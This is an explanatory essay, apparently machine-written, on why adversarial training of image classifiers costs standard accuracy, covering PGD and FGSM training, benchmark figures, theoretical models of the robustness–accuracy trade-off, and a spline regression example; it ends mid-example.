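# Why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, in classifiers and in learned control policies

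## What adversarial training does and what it costs

Adversarial training fits a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its input do not change its answer. It grew out of work on image classifiers, which can score very well on ordinary test images yet fail on altered copies that look identical to a person. Adversarial training partly fixes this weakness, but it usually also makes the network less accurate on unaltered images. Researchers have disagreed about why since at least 2018. The same question arises for policies, which here are neural networks that map what an agent, such as a robot, observes to what it does. A policy runs in closed loop when each action changes the next observation, so errors can accumulate.

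### Adversarial examples and two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known one. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted the image's values up or down by .007 on the network's internal scale, the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern of shifts does not itself depict a gibbon. When GoogLeNet was given only the pattern, its top label was "nematode", at 8.2%.

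Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes to an input can greatly change a deep network's output because such networks behave linearly enough for small effects to add up. Take a model that multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If it has n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by εmn. Even a small image has thousands of inputs, so the total can change a lot when ε is tiny. Random shifts of the same size have much less effect because they mostly cancel.

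The perturbation set is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input, and the budget, written ε, limits their size. Most image papers use the ℓ∞ set, in which each colour value may move by at most ε, independently of the others. They give ε either in steps of the 0-to-255 colour scale or as a fraction, so "ε = 8" and "8/255" are the same budget. With this budget, a colour value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The ℓ2 set instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A set can also consist of rotations and small shifts of the image, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the right set depends on the domain. The mathematical definition of a set does not guarantee that all the changes in it are harmless.

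Standard accuracy is accuracy on unchanged test inputs (papers also call it clean, natural or nominal accuracy). Robust accuracy is accuracy when an attacker changes every test input in the worst way the perturbation set allows. Researchers can't compute the worst change exactly for a large network, so they run a particular attack and measure the fraction of inputs that the model still gets right. This fraction is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may find failures that this one missed. The current standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), is AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses for all its entries.

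### The objective and one training step

Standard training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. Adversarial training places a maximum inside the average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their method on this form:

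$$\underbrace{\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]}_{\text{standard}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]}_{\text{adversarial}}$$

Here x is an input, y its label, δ a change to x, and 𝒮 the perturbation set. In practice, the average runs over the training set. The attacker tries to maximize the inner loss, while the trainer tries to minimize the resulting average. If the adversarial loss is close to zero, hardly any permitted change can fool the network, including changes from attacks that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee makes the formula attractive, but it holds only to the extent that one can solve the inner problem.

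Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves it approximately. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues set ε = 8 and took seven steps of size 2. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and shift every colour value by a random amount between −8 and +8.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Keep only the sign of each component, and move each colour value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
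3. Project back into the budget: any value that now lies more than 8 from its original goes back to exactly 8 away.
4. Repeat the move and the projection until there have been seven moves.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the changed images but with their original labels, and update the weights.

A colour value of 100 might start at 103. If the gradient keeps the same positive sign, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108, and there it stays. In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection, each move is

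$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big).$$

Updating the weights changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst-case input is still a valid descent direction for the whole min-max problem. But kinked activation functions break the smoothness assumption, and seven steps of PGD find only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image, the final losses clustered tightly. A much worse perturbation could still exist somewhere that gradient methods do not reach. Adversarial training also needs eight gradient computations for each weight update, while standard training needs one.

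The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used to make the gibbon, needs only one gradient for the attack. It jumps straight to the edge of the budget:

$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y).$$

The change FGSM makes to an input is exactly the worst one for logistic regression, but for a deep network it is the worst only if the loss is close to linear across the whole budget. Adversarial training does not always lower standard accuracy. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of ordinary and FGSM losses, the error on unchanged images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

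Training against a weak one-step attack such as FGSM can fail badly. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, Mądry and colleagues found that an FGSM-trained network correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM images, 90.3% of unchanged images, and 0.0% of images attacked with PGD. The network had overfitted to the narrow family of changes that a one-step attack produces, and higher accuracy on attacked images than on unchanged ones is a warning sign of this. The same network trained against PGD got 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD. Later one-step methods add noise first and come much closer to PGD training, but they can still fail. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared a noisy version of FGSM training with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100. The noisy version stayed within about a percentage point of PGD training at three attack sizes, but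 at a fourth it fell to 0.00%, while PGD training kept 4.13%.

### How much accuracy it costs

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, put the cost on CIFAR-10 into one small table:

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Standard accuracy, training images | 100% | 100% |
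| Robust accuracy, training images | not given | 100% |

The test figures match those Mądry and colleagues had published for a wide residual network at ε = 8. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy by 42.3 points and lowers standard accuracy by 7.9 points. The network's errors on unchanged images more than double, from about 5 in a hundred to about 13.

In the bottom half of the table, both networks classify every training image correctly, and the adversarially trained one does so even under attack. All of the lost accuracy therefore comes from a larger generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on the training data and on new data from the same source. On unchanged images, that gap is 4.8 points after standard training and 12.7 after adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues also ran their own CIFAR-10 experiments with smaller budgets of 1/255 to 4/255, and reached 100%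 standard training accuracy in every run and more than 98% under attack in most.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, it uses a published standard accuracy for exactly the same architecture. These robust models trail by 7.92 points on average, almost the same gap as in 2019, with individual gaps ranging from 2.18 to 15.76 points. The average gap is 13.96 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 8.52 points on the much larger ImageNet collection at half the perturbation budget. Models now gain more robustness for a similar loss of standard accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the list has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% standard accuracy. Bunzel took the baselines from published results instead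 of training each network both ways, so the gaps also reflect differences in training recipe and extra data. The best figures also come from large networks. On an eighteen-layer network, AWP, one of the leading methods compared in *Robust Alignment* (2026), gets 81.11% standard accuracy and 50.09% under AutoAttack.

Two other questions often get confused with the drop in standard accuracy. The first is how much data a learner needs for high *robust* accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and others that robust learning may need more data than standard learning. But that result concerns attacked inputs, and a method could need a great deal of data for robustness without losing any accuracy on clean images. The second is why robust test accuracy can peak and then decline if training continues, which concerns when to stop training and comes up again with the training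 objectives.

### Where the lost accuracy could come from

Four things could explain the loss of standard accuracy: failed optimisation, a model class that is too small, limited training data, or an inherent conflict between standard accuracy and robustness. Each calls for a different remedy and should produce different observable effects.

If optimisation fails, the training loss stays high even though the network could represent a better solution. Changing the starting weights or the optimiser then removes the drop in standard accuracy, with the same data and architecture. This has happened at least once. Tsipras and colleagues reported a drop in standard accuracy on MNIST, which Raghunathan and colleagues attributed to a network that had not converged even after many passes through the data. When Raghunathan and colleagues used another common rule for setting the starting weights, they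 saw no drop at the same level of robustness. Standard training worked well under either rule, which makes this kind of failure easy to miss.

A hypothesis class is the set of functions that a given model can represent. If it is too small, the training loss also stays high, but a bigger network will lower it and a better optimiser won't. Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks against PGD, one with layers ten times wider than the other. The narrow network finished with an average training loss of 1.11, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 33% on the correct label, and adversarial training lowered its standard accuracy by 13.3 points. The wide network finished at 0.0218, or about 98%, and its accuracy fell by 7.9 points. Limited capacity therefore explains part of the narrow network's drop in accuracy. It explains the wide network's drop poorly, because that network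 fits its training data almost perfectly, though fitting the training images and their surroundings does not prove that the class contains a function that is right everywhere else. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that, for two-class problems with no limit on the hypothesis class, the decision boundary of the best robust classifier stays close to that of the most accurate one, and gets closer as ε shrinks.

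If a finite sample causes the drop in standard accuracy, the model should fit the training data perfectly but do worse on test data, and the drop should shrink as training examples are added. The 2019 table shows the perfect fit and the worse test accuracy. It does not quite rule out the optimiser as the cause, because many settings of the weights fit the training set perfectly and the training procedure may pick a bad one. To test this, Raghunathan and colleagues built a small regression problem with a convex loss, in which every minimum is a global minimum, and standard performance still dropped.

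The remaining explanation is that standard accuracy and robustness conflict. The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest standard error possible given full knowledge of the data distribution. If it is not robust, neither more data nor a larger network will help, so the sign of conflict is a loss of accuracy that persists in the limit of infinite data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that such a loss can occur. Outside one special setting, any positive perturbation budget leaves the standard error above the optimum by a fixed amount, however large the sample.

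Raghunathan and colleagues argue that ordinary image benchmarks are different because their perturbations are consistent, meaning that they leave the distribution of the correct output unchanged. If so, the Bayes-optimal predictor gives the same output across the whole perturbation set, and its worst-case loss equals its ordinary loss. Any other predictor has a worst-case loss at least as large as its own ordinary loss, which is at least as large as the Bayes-optimal predictor's, so the Bayes-optimal predictor minimises both. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the perturbations being consistent, which they assume for photographs and do not measure. Tsipras and colleagues doubt this assumption, because a classifier may owe its last few points of accuracy to faint patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026)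 still cites conflicts in the data and fragile but predictive features as explanations from earlier work.

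## Conflicts that lie in the data or in the model class

The case for an inherent conflict between standard accuracy and robustness rests mostly on small artificial problems where one can work out the best classifier exactly. Tsipras and colleagues built one of the first, in which the features that give the highest standard accuracy are also the easiest for an attacker to reverse, so a robust classifier cannot use them.

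### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)\ \text{independently}$$

The first feature equals the label with probability p = 0.95. The other d = 10,000 features are each nearly all noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted only η = 0.03 from zero towards the label. A classifier that used only the sign of one of these weak features would be right 51.2% of the time.

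Averaging the weak features works far better. The average of d independent features still has mean ηy, but its standard deviation shrinks to 1/√d, which is 0.01 here. The average therefore has the right sign unless the noise exceeds three standard deviations, and the accuracy is

$$\Phi(\eta\sqrt d)=\Phi(3)\approx 99.87\%,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

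An attacker can now move every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, which is tiny next to the noise in any one feature. But the attacker moves all 10,000 in the same direction, against the label, so the average moves by the full 0.06. Its mean goes from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy drops to Φ(−3), about 0.13%. A shift of 0.03 would bring the mean to zero and accuracy to 50%. The first feature is always +1 or −1, and a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

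| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Bayes-optimal combination of all features | 99.95% | at most 0.6% |
| First feature alone | 95% | 95% |

Adversarial training produces the classifier in the bottom row. For a linear classifier with weights w, the margin is ywᵀx, which is positive when the answer is right, and the worst perturbation lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.03 to the expected margin, but an attack can subtract 0.06, so the classifier does better under attack with that weight set to zero. A unit of weight on the first feature adds 0.9, and an attack can subtract only the same 0.06. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a support vector machine, a linear classifier that training penalises for small margins, when η is at least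 4/√d. Standard training gives it over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training makes both equal to p.

### Why no classifier escapes

Perhaps some cleverer classifier could use the weak features and still resist the attack. Tsipras and colleagues rule this out. In their problem, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

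$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η. For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. At 95% the bound is 95%, which the first feature alone reaches, so nobody can tighten it there.

The proof uses one fixed attacker, who subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves the first feature alone. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 input have exactly the distribution that belongs to −1, and vice versa. Two numbers then describe everything that matters about the classifier:

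- A is how often it goes against both the first feature and the weak features when they point to the same label.
- B is how often it sides with the first feature when the weak features point the other way.

On unchanged inputs the weak features always point to the true label, and the first feature agrees with them with probability p. The classifier's standard error is therefore pA + (1 − p)B, which is at most δ by assumption. Under attack the weak features always point to the wrong label. With probability p the first feature is still right, and the classifier is correct if it sides with that feature. Otherwise both are wrong, and the classifier is correct only if it goes against both. Its accuracy against this attacker is

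$$pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big(pA+(1-p)B\big)\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

The first inequality holds because p is at least one half. The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. The first feature disagrees with the weak ones on 5% of natural inputs, and a very accurate classifier has to follow the weak ones there. The attacker creates the same disagreement on 95% of inputs, and the classifier has no way to distinguish these from the natural cases.

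The theorem covers every classifier, however complex, even one built with full knowledge of the distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training put some weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training ignored those pixels. Standard training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness.

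If photographs contain predictive features of many strengths, adversarial training with a larger perturbation budget should make more of them unusable and lower standard accuracy further. The CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues fit this. Standard accuracy was 92.20% without adversarial training, and 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% with it at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, filling half of each batch with unchanged images raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. I think these results are only weak evidence for the explanation, because a finite sample or a small model could also make the accuracy loss grow with the budget.

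### When the attacker changes the right answer

Standard and robust accuracy can conflict even with a single feature. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) draw inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, divide that range into intervals of length ε, and label the intervals alternately −1 and +1. With ε = 0.1, inputs below 0.1 are negative and those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels every interval correctly, so its standard error is 0. But every input lies within ε of an interval with the other label, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can always cause an error, and the classifier's robust error is 1. For example, moving the positive input 0.13 to 0.09 changes the classifier's output to −1. The attacker can't change the output of a classifier that always outputs +1, so that classifier's standard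 and robust errors are both 1/2, which is the lowest possible robust error in this problem.

No classifier is best on both measures in either problem, because the attacker can turn an input into one with a different correct label. When the attacker moves 0.13 to 0.09, the correct label becomes −1, and a classifier that answers −1 is marked wrong only because the input keeps its original label. Something similar happens in the problem with 10,000 weak features. For a typical +1 input whose first feature is +1, the weak features average 0.03 before the attack and −0.03 after it. An observer who knew the whole distribution would then put the odds at more than three million to one in favour of −1.

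Raghunathan and colleagues object to the Tsipras model on this ground, since they assume that small changes to a photograph leave its correct label unchanged. If human judgement defines the label, the objection seems correct to me, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after every colour value has moved by 8 steps. But a classifier can improve its standard accuracy by using any pattern that correlates with the labels in a dataset, whether or not people can see it. Tsipras and colleagues note that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

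The objection doesn't apply to their weaker claim that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists for a benchmark, today's networks may rely on such patterns and lose accuracy when adversarial training removes that reliance.

### Separated classes and fragile features

One way to test the premise is to measure how far apart the classes are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, did this and found that real image datasets are separated, meaning that images with different labels always lie some minimum distance apart. Call that distance 2r. For a budget of 8/255, it is enough that any two such images differ by more than 16 steps in at least one colour value. With two classes, one can then write down an accurate and robust function directly:

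$$f(x)=\frac{\operatorname{dist}(x,\ \text{negative inputs})-\operatorname{dist}(x,\ \text{positive inputs})}{2r}$$

At a positive input the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Moving the input by t changes each distance by at most t, and therefore changes f by at most t/r, so no perturbation smaller than r can change the sign of f. A function whose rate of change is bounded in this way is called Lipschitz, and the bound is its Lipschitz constant. Yang and colleagues prove that locally Lipschitz functions can be both accurate and robust on separated data, and conclude that benchmark datasets contain no inherent trade-off between the two. They attribute the trade-off seen in practice to training methods, which either fail to make networks smooth enough around the data or generalise too poorly. In their experiments, generalisation improved when they added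 dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

This argument has a gap, however, because a finite dataset can be separated even when the distribution it was drawn from is not. The Tsipras model is an example. With 10,000 weak features, a +1 input and a −1 input will typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while separation at ε = 0.06 needs a difference of only 0.12. Any dataset of realistic size from this model would pass the test easily, yet by the theorem, no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new inputs. The function f fits the inputs it was built from, including any test inputs whose labels were used to build it, but it can still be wrong on new ones. Yang and colleagues' finding therefore removes one possible obstacle, but the distribution of photographs could still contain the conflict.

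Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) take the opposite view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They attribute adversarial examples to features that are highly predictive but brittle, and find such features throughout standard datasets. In one experiment, they perturbed images until a network classified them as a different target class, then relabelled them with that class. The images look mislabelled to a person, but networks trained on them still generalised to the original data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that when the target class is random, only the brittle features predict the new label. Ilyas and colleagues also built a dataset that kept only robust features, and standard training on it produced a fairly robust network.

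If this is right, adversarial training throws away real information about the label. Others doubt that this explanation is complete. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes a kind of adversarial example that uses no fragile but predictive feature and instead comes from a blind spot in one set of weights. Removing a blind spot should not lower accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that fragile features are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Adversarial examples often fool several networks at once. The Tsipras model predicts this because classifiers trained on separate samples all rely on the same weak features. Blind spots specific to one set of weights would give no reason to expect it.

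Widespread fragile features do not prove a conflict, because the robust features might be enough without them. If p = 1 in the Tsipras model, the weak features are as predictive and fragile as before, but the first feature always matches the label, so a classifier can use it alone without losing accuracy. The size of the conflict depends on how well the robust features predict the label on their own, and I don't know of a measurement of that for photographs.

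Robust features may also be hard to find. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists. One input coordinate always has the same sign as the label, so a learner can easily reach 100% standard accuracy with a linear classifier. The robust classifier uses other coordinates, which determine the label by a rule that differs from problem to problem. Every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family. This result limits robust accuracy and does not by itself imply a loss of standard accuracy, but it weakens a common inference from human vision. Human vision may show that a robust classifier exists, but a learner with a finite dataset may still be unable to find it.

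### Models too simple to be robust

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, put the blame on the hypothesis class instead of the data. On this view accurate and robust classifiers exist, but they are more complicated than merely accurate ones. As Morris and colleagues report the result, every linear classifier for a particular problem satisfies

$$(\text{robust error}) + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

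for some γ > 0. When the standard error goes to zero, the robust error has to go to one. If γ were 1/2, for example, a linear classifier with 1% standard error would have at least 90% robust error.

A small change to the Tsipras model shows how a more complex classifier can help. The modified model drops the first feature and keeps 10,000 weak ones with mean 0.03y, but each is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 51.5% of the time. Averaging still gives about 99.9% standard accuracy, and a shift of 0.06 still reverses the average. But a classifier that rounds every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before averaging undoes any shift smaller than 1, so it gets 99.9% standard and robust accuracy. A linear classifier cannot round, so the attack defeats it if it pools enough features to be accurate.

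The means are the same as before, and the variances are almost the same. But a shifted feature, at 0.94 say, can now be distinguished from a natural one, so the attack doesn't change the right answer. Rounding would not help with the original normally distributed features. Morris and colleagues, too, describe the Tsipras result as one about linear classifiers, but the theorem covers all classifiers, so Nakkiran's explanation cannot replace it.

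One objection to Nakkiran is that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks can't be too simple, because they fit their training images even under attack.

I think this reply is good as far as it goes, but a function can fit 50,000 images and their surroundings and still change abruptly everywhere else. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, show that the difference can be large. Fitting n training points takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the dimension of the input. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the law as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If the labels contain noise and a model with P parameters fits them to an error below the noise level by a margin κ, then, up to logarithmic factors,

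$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\kappa\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}\,.$$

The proof is essentially a counting argument. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function is close to its average value on almost every input, a property called isoperimetry. To fit noisy labels, the function has to rise and fall with the noise, and for one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L the chance of this is around exp(−κ²nd/L²), ignoring constants. A class with P parameters contains roughly exp(P) functions that differ noticeably. For one of them to fit the labels, P must be at least about κ²nd/L², and solving for L gives the bound.

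CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 colour values each, so nd is about 154 million. A model with 50,000 parameters could in principle fit the labels, but the square root in the bound would be about 55. With 40 million parameters, about the size of a wide residual network, it is about 2. By this rough count, the large networks are close to the size a smooth fit requires, but the law omits constants, so we can't tell from it whether they fall short.

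Several conditions limit how far the law applies to photographs. It concerns models that fit noise in the labels, so it doesn't explain roughness where the labels are clean. Having enough parameters also doesn't guarantee a smooth fit, and photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry, which the law assumes. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any distribution on a bounded space, but its lower bound for networks is of order √(n/P), without the factor d, and so requires no more parameters than ordinary fitting does. The paper's other bound holds for functions of any complexity and grows as n to the power 1/d. For CIFAR-10 this is 1.004, which is too small to rule out a smooth fit.

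Later work has closed some of the other gaps. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension from squared error to the usual classification losses, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* covers models with several outputs and more kinds of distribution. So the reply to Nakkiran refutes the claim that these networks are too small for their training set. It leaves open whether they can represent a function that is also robust on new images, and the law of robustness doesn't settle that for CIFAR-10.

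### How far the best robust classifier has to move

If the hypothesis class is unrestricted, the best robust decision boundary stays close to the Bayes-optimal one. Morris and colleagues show that the distance between them is at most of order ε when the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, and at most of order √ε when it has corners. They assume that the data have a density everywhere and that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other with distance from the boundary.

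The difference between ε and √ε comes from the length of the boundary. Under attack, a classifier also errs on inputs within ε of its boundary, so adversarial training in effect adds a penalty of about ε per unit of boundary length. Rounding off a corner at scale r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces the penalty by about εr. It also misclassifies a small region near the corner. The area of that region grows as r², and the classes are nearly balanced there, with an imbalance that grows as r, so the rounding adds about r³ to the error. This increase matches the reduction in the penalty when r is about √ε.

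These results are consistent with the alternating intervals example because they hold for a fixed distribution, while Zhang and colleagues redraw the intervals for every budget ε. If the interval width is instead fixed at w, the classifier that follows the intervals errs under attack on about 2ε/w of the inputs. When ε is below w/4, this is less than the constant classifier's error of 1/2, so the accurate classifier is also the most robust one. The conflict exists only when the budget is large compared with the distance over which labels change.

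The guarantee is much weaker in high dimensions. For smooth boundaries, the constant in front of ε grows in proportion to d. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.06, the product dε is 600, so the guarantee does not rule out the kind of conflict that Tsipras and colleagues found. Even if the boundaries are close together, accuracy can still fall substantially when many inputs lie between them. Morris and colleagues extend the result to finite samples, but the number of samples must grow at least as fast as ε to the power −3d/2. For inputs of CIFAR-10's size and ε = 8/255, that number has nearly 7,000 digits.

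In the in-context learning result, by contrast, the loss of standard accuracy persists however much data there is. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* studies a simplified transformer that reads labelled examples as part of its input and then classifies a new input without changing its weights. The tasks share features, but each task rotates them differently, and the transformer must infer the rotation from the examples.

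Feature i has mean μᵢ, signed by the label, and variance λᵢ. With unlimited data, standard training leads the transformer to weight the feature by μᵢ/λᵢ, so features with little noise get large weights even if their means are small. An attacker can easily cancel a small mean. Adversarial training leads the transformer to use μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) instead, where τ grows with the attack budget and reduces those large weights.

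Two features are enough to show the effect. The first has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The standard weights are 1 and 20, and they give 98.7% standard accuracy. Under an attack of Euclidean length 0.54, accuracy falls to 0.5%. For this budget τ is 1, so the robust weights are 0.5 and about 0.2. They give 69.2% accuracy under an attack of the same length but lower standard accuracy to 86.0%.

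The accuracy loss disappears only if every direction that carries information has the same variance, because then τ shrinks all the weights by the same factor and the decisions stay the same. The hypothesis class does not cause the loss, since a deep enough transformer of this kind can represent both optimal classifiers. But the two classes are overlapping normal distributions, so the attacker can again change the right answer, and Raghunathan and colleagues' objection also applies.

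The same paper also tested six-layer transformers on two-class tasks made from real images. On tasks from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On tasks from Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, less than the spread between runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. The limited number of training images could explain these drops in standard accuracy just as well as a conflict in the data could.

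## A learning problem in which adversarial training generalises worse

Every conflict between robustness and accuracy so far has required either an attacker who can change the right answer or a model too simple to be robust. The convex regression problem of Raghunathan and colleagues involves neither, because the best predictor is robust and the model class contains it. Convexity rules out failed optimisation as the cause of the worse generalisation. A weak attack can't be the cause either, because the trainer can check all three permitted versions of each input. The remaining explanation is the limited number of training examples.

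The result is surprising because robust training gives the learner a true fact about the target function, that small perturbations do not change its output. Facts like this normally help. For example, the Lasso, a regression method that favours solutions with few nonzero weights, does well when the true solution has few.

### Building the staircase

Each input x is a single number. Most inputs are anchor points, the whole numbers from 0 to s − 1. With a small total probability δ, an input instead falls a distance ε to the left or right of its anchor. To draw an input, pick an anchor i from a fixed list of probabilities and set

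$$x=\begin{cases} i & \text{with probability } 1-\delta\\ i-\varepsilon & \text{with probability } \delta/2\\ i+\varepsilon & \text{with probability } \delta/2\end{cases}$$

The target is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, written ⌊x⌉, times a slope m, plus noise of standard deviation σ:

$$y=m\lfloor x\rceil+\sigma v,\qquad v\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

With m = 1 and ε = 0.25, the inputs 2.75, 3 and 3.25 all have the target 3, apart from noise. The graph of the noiseless target is a staircase with a flat step around each anchor. The anchors alone lie on the line y = x, so a learner that sees only anchors has no evidence of the steps.

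The attacker may replace x with any member of its invariance set,

$$B(x)=\{\lfloor x\rceil-\varepsilon,\ \lfloor x\rceil,\ \lfloor x\rceil+\varepsilon\}.$$

Since ε is below 1/2, all three members of a set round to the same anchor, and the attacker never changes the right answer. The sets in the staircase also do not overlap, so a robust function can increase in the gaps between them. In the alternating intervals of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, a chain of small permitted moves links every input to every other, so only a constant function can be fully robust.

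The learner fits a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that join at points called knots. Raghunathan and colleagues put a knot at every possible input, so some spline passes through all the correct values. With 10 stairs there are 30 possible inputs and 32 adjustable coefficients. The roughness of a curve is

$$\|f\|^2=\int f''(t)^2\,dt,$$

which is zero for any straight line, however steep. A staircase has high roughness because it bends at both ends of every step.

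The standard and robust estimators both trade squared error against roughness, with a weight λ:

$$\hat f^{\,\text{std}}_n=\arg\min_f\ \sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2$$

$$\hat f^{\,\text{rob}}_n=\arg\min_f\ \sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\tilde x\in B(x_i)}\big(f(\tilde x)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2$$

Both problems are convex. The prediction is linear in the spline's coefficients, so each squared error is convex in them, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

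### Both estimators have the same target

Write f\* for the noiseless target, f\*(x) = m⌊x⌉. For any other function f,

$$\mathbb E\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)}(f(\tilde x)-y)^2\ \ge\ \mathbb E(f(x)-y)^2\ \ge\ \mathbb E(f^*(x)-y)^2\ =\ \mathbb E\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)}(f^*(\tilde x)-y)^2 .$$

The earlier argument about consistent perturbations also applies to squared error. The function f\* is the mean of y given x, so it minimises the standard loss. Because f\* takes one value on each invariance set, it also minimises the robust loss.

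The roughness penalty does not change this, because the squared errors are summed over n examples and eventually outweigh a fixed λ. Every possible input has positive probability, so both curves approach the correct value at all of them. Raghunathan and colleagues prove the same for classification under a weaker condition, in which the attacker may shift the label probabilities as long as the most likely label stays the same.

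### How the robust curve goes wrong

Each of the first five anchors is 20 times as likely as each later one, a ratio Raghunathan and colleagues chose to exaggerate the effect. With 10 stairs, the last five anchors together have a probability of about 4.8%. A training set of 40 points misses all five about one time in seven, and on average it misses three or four of them.

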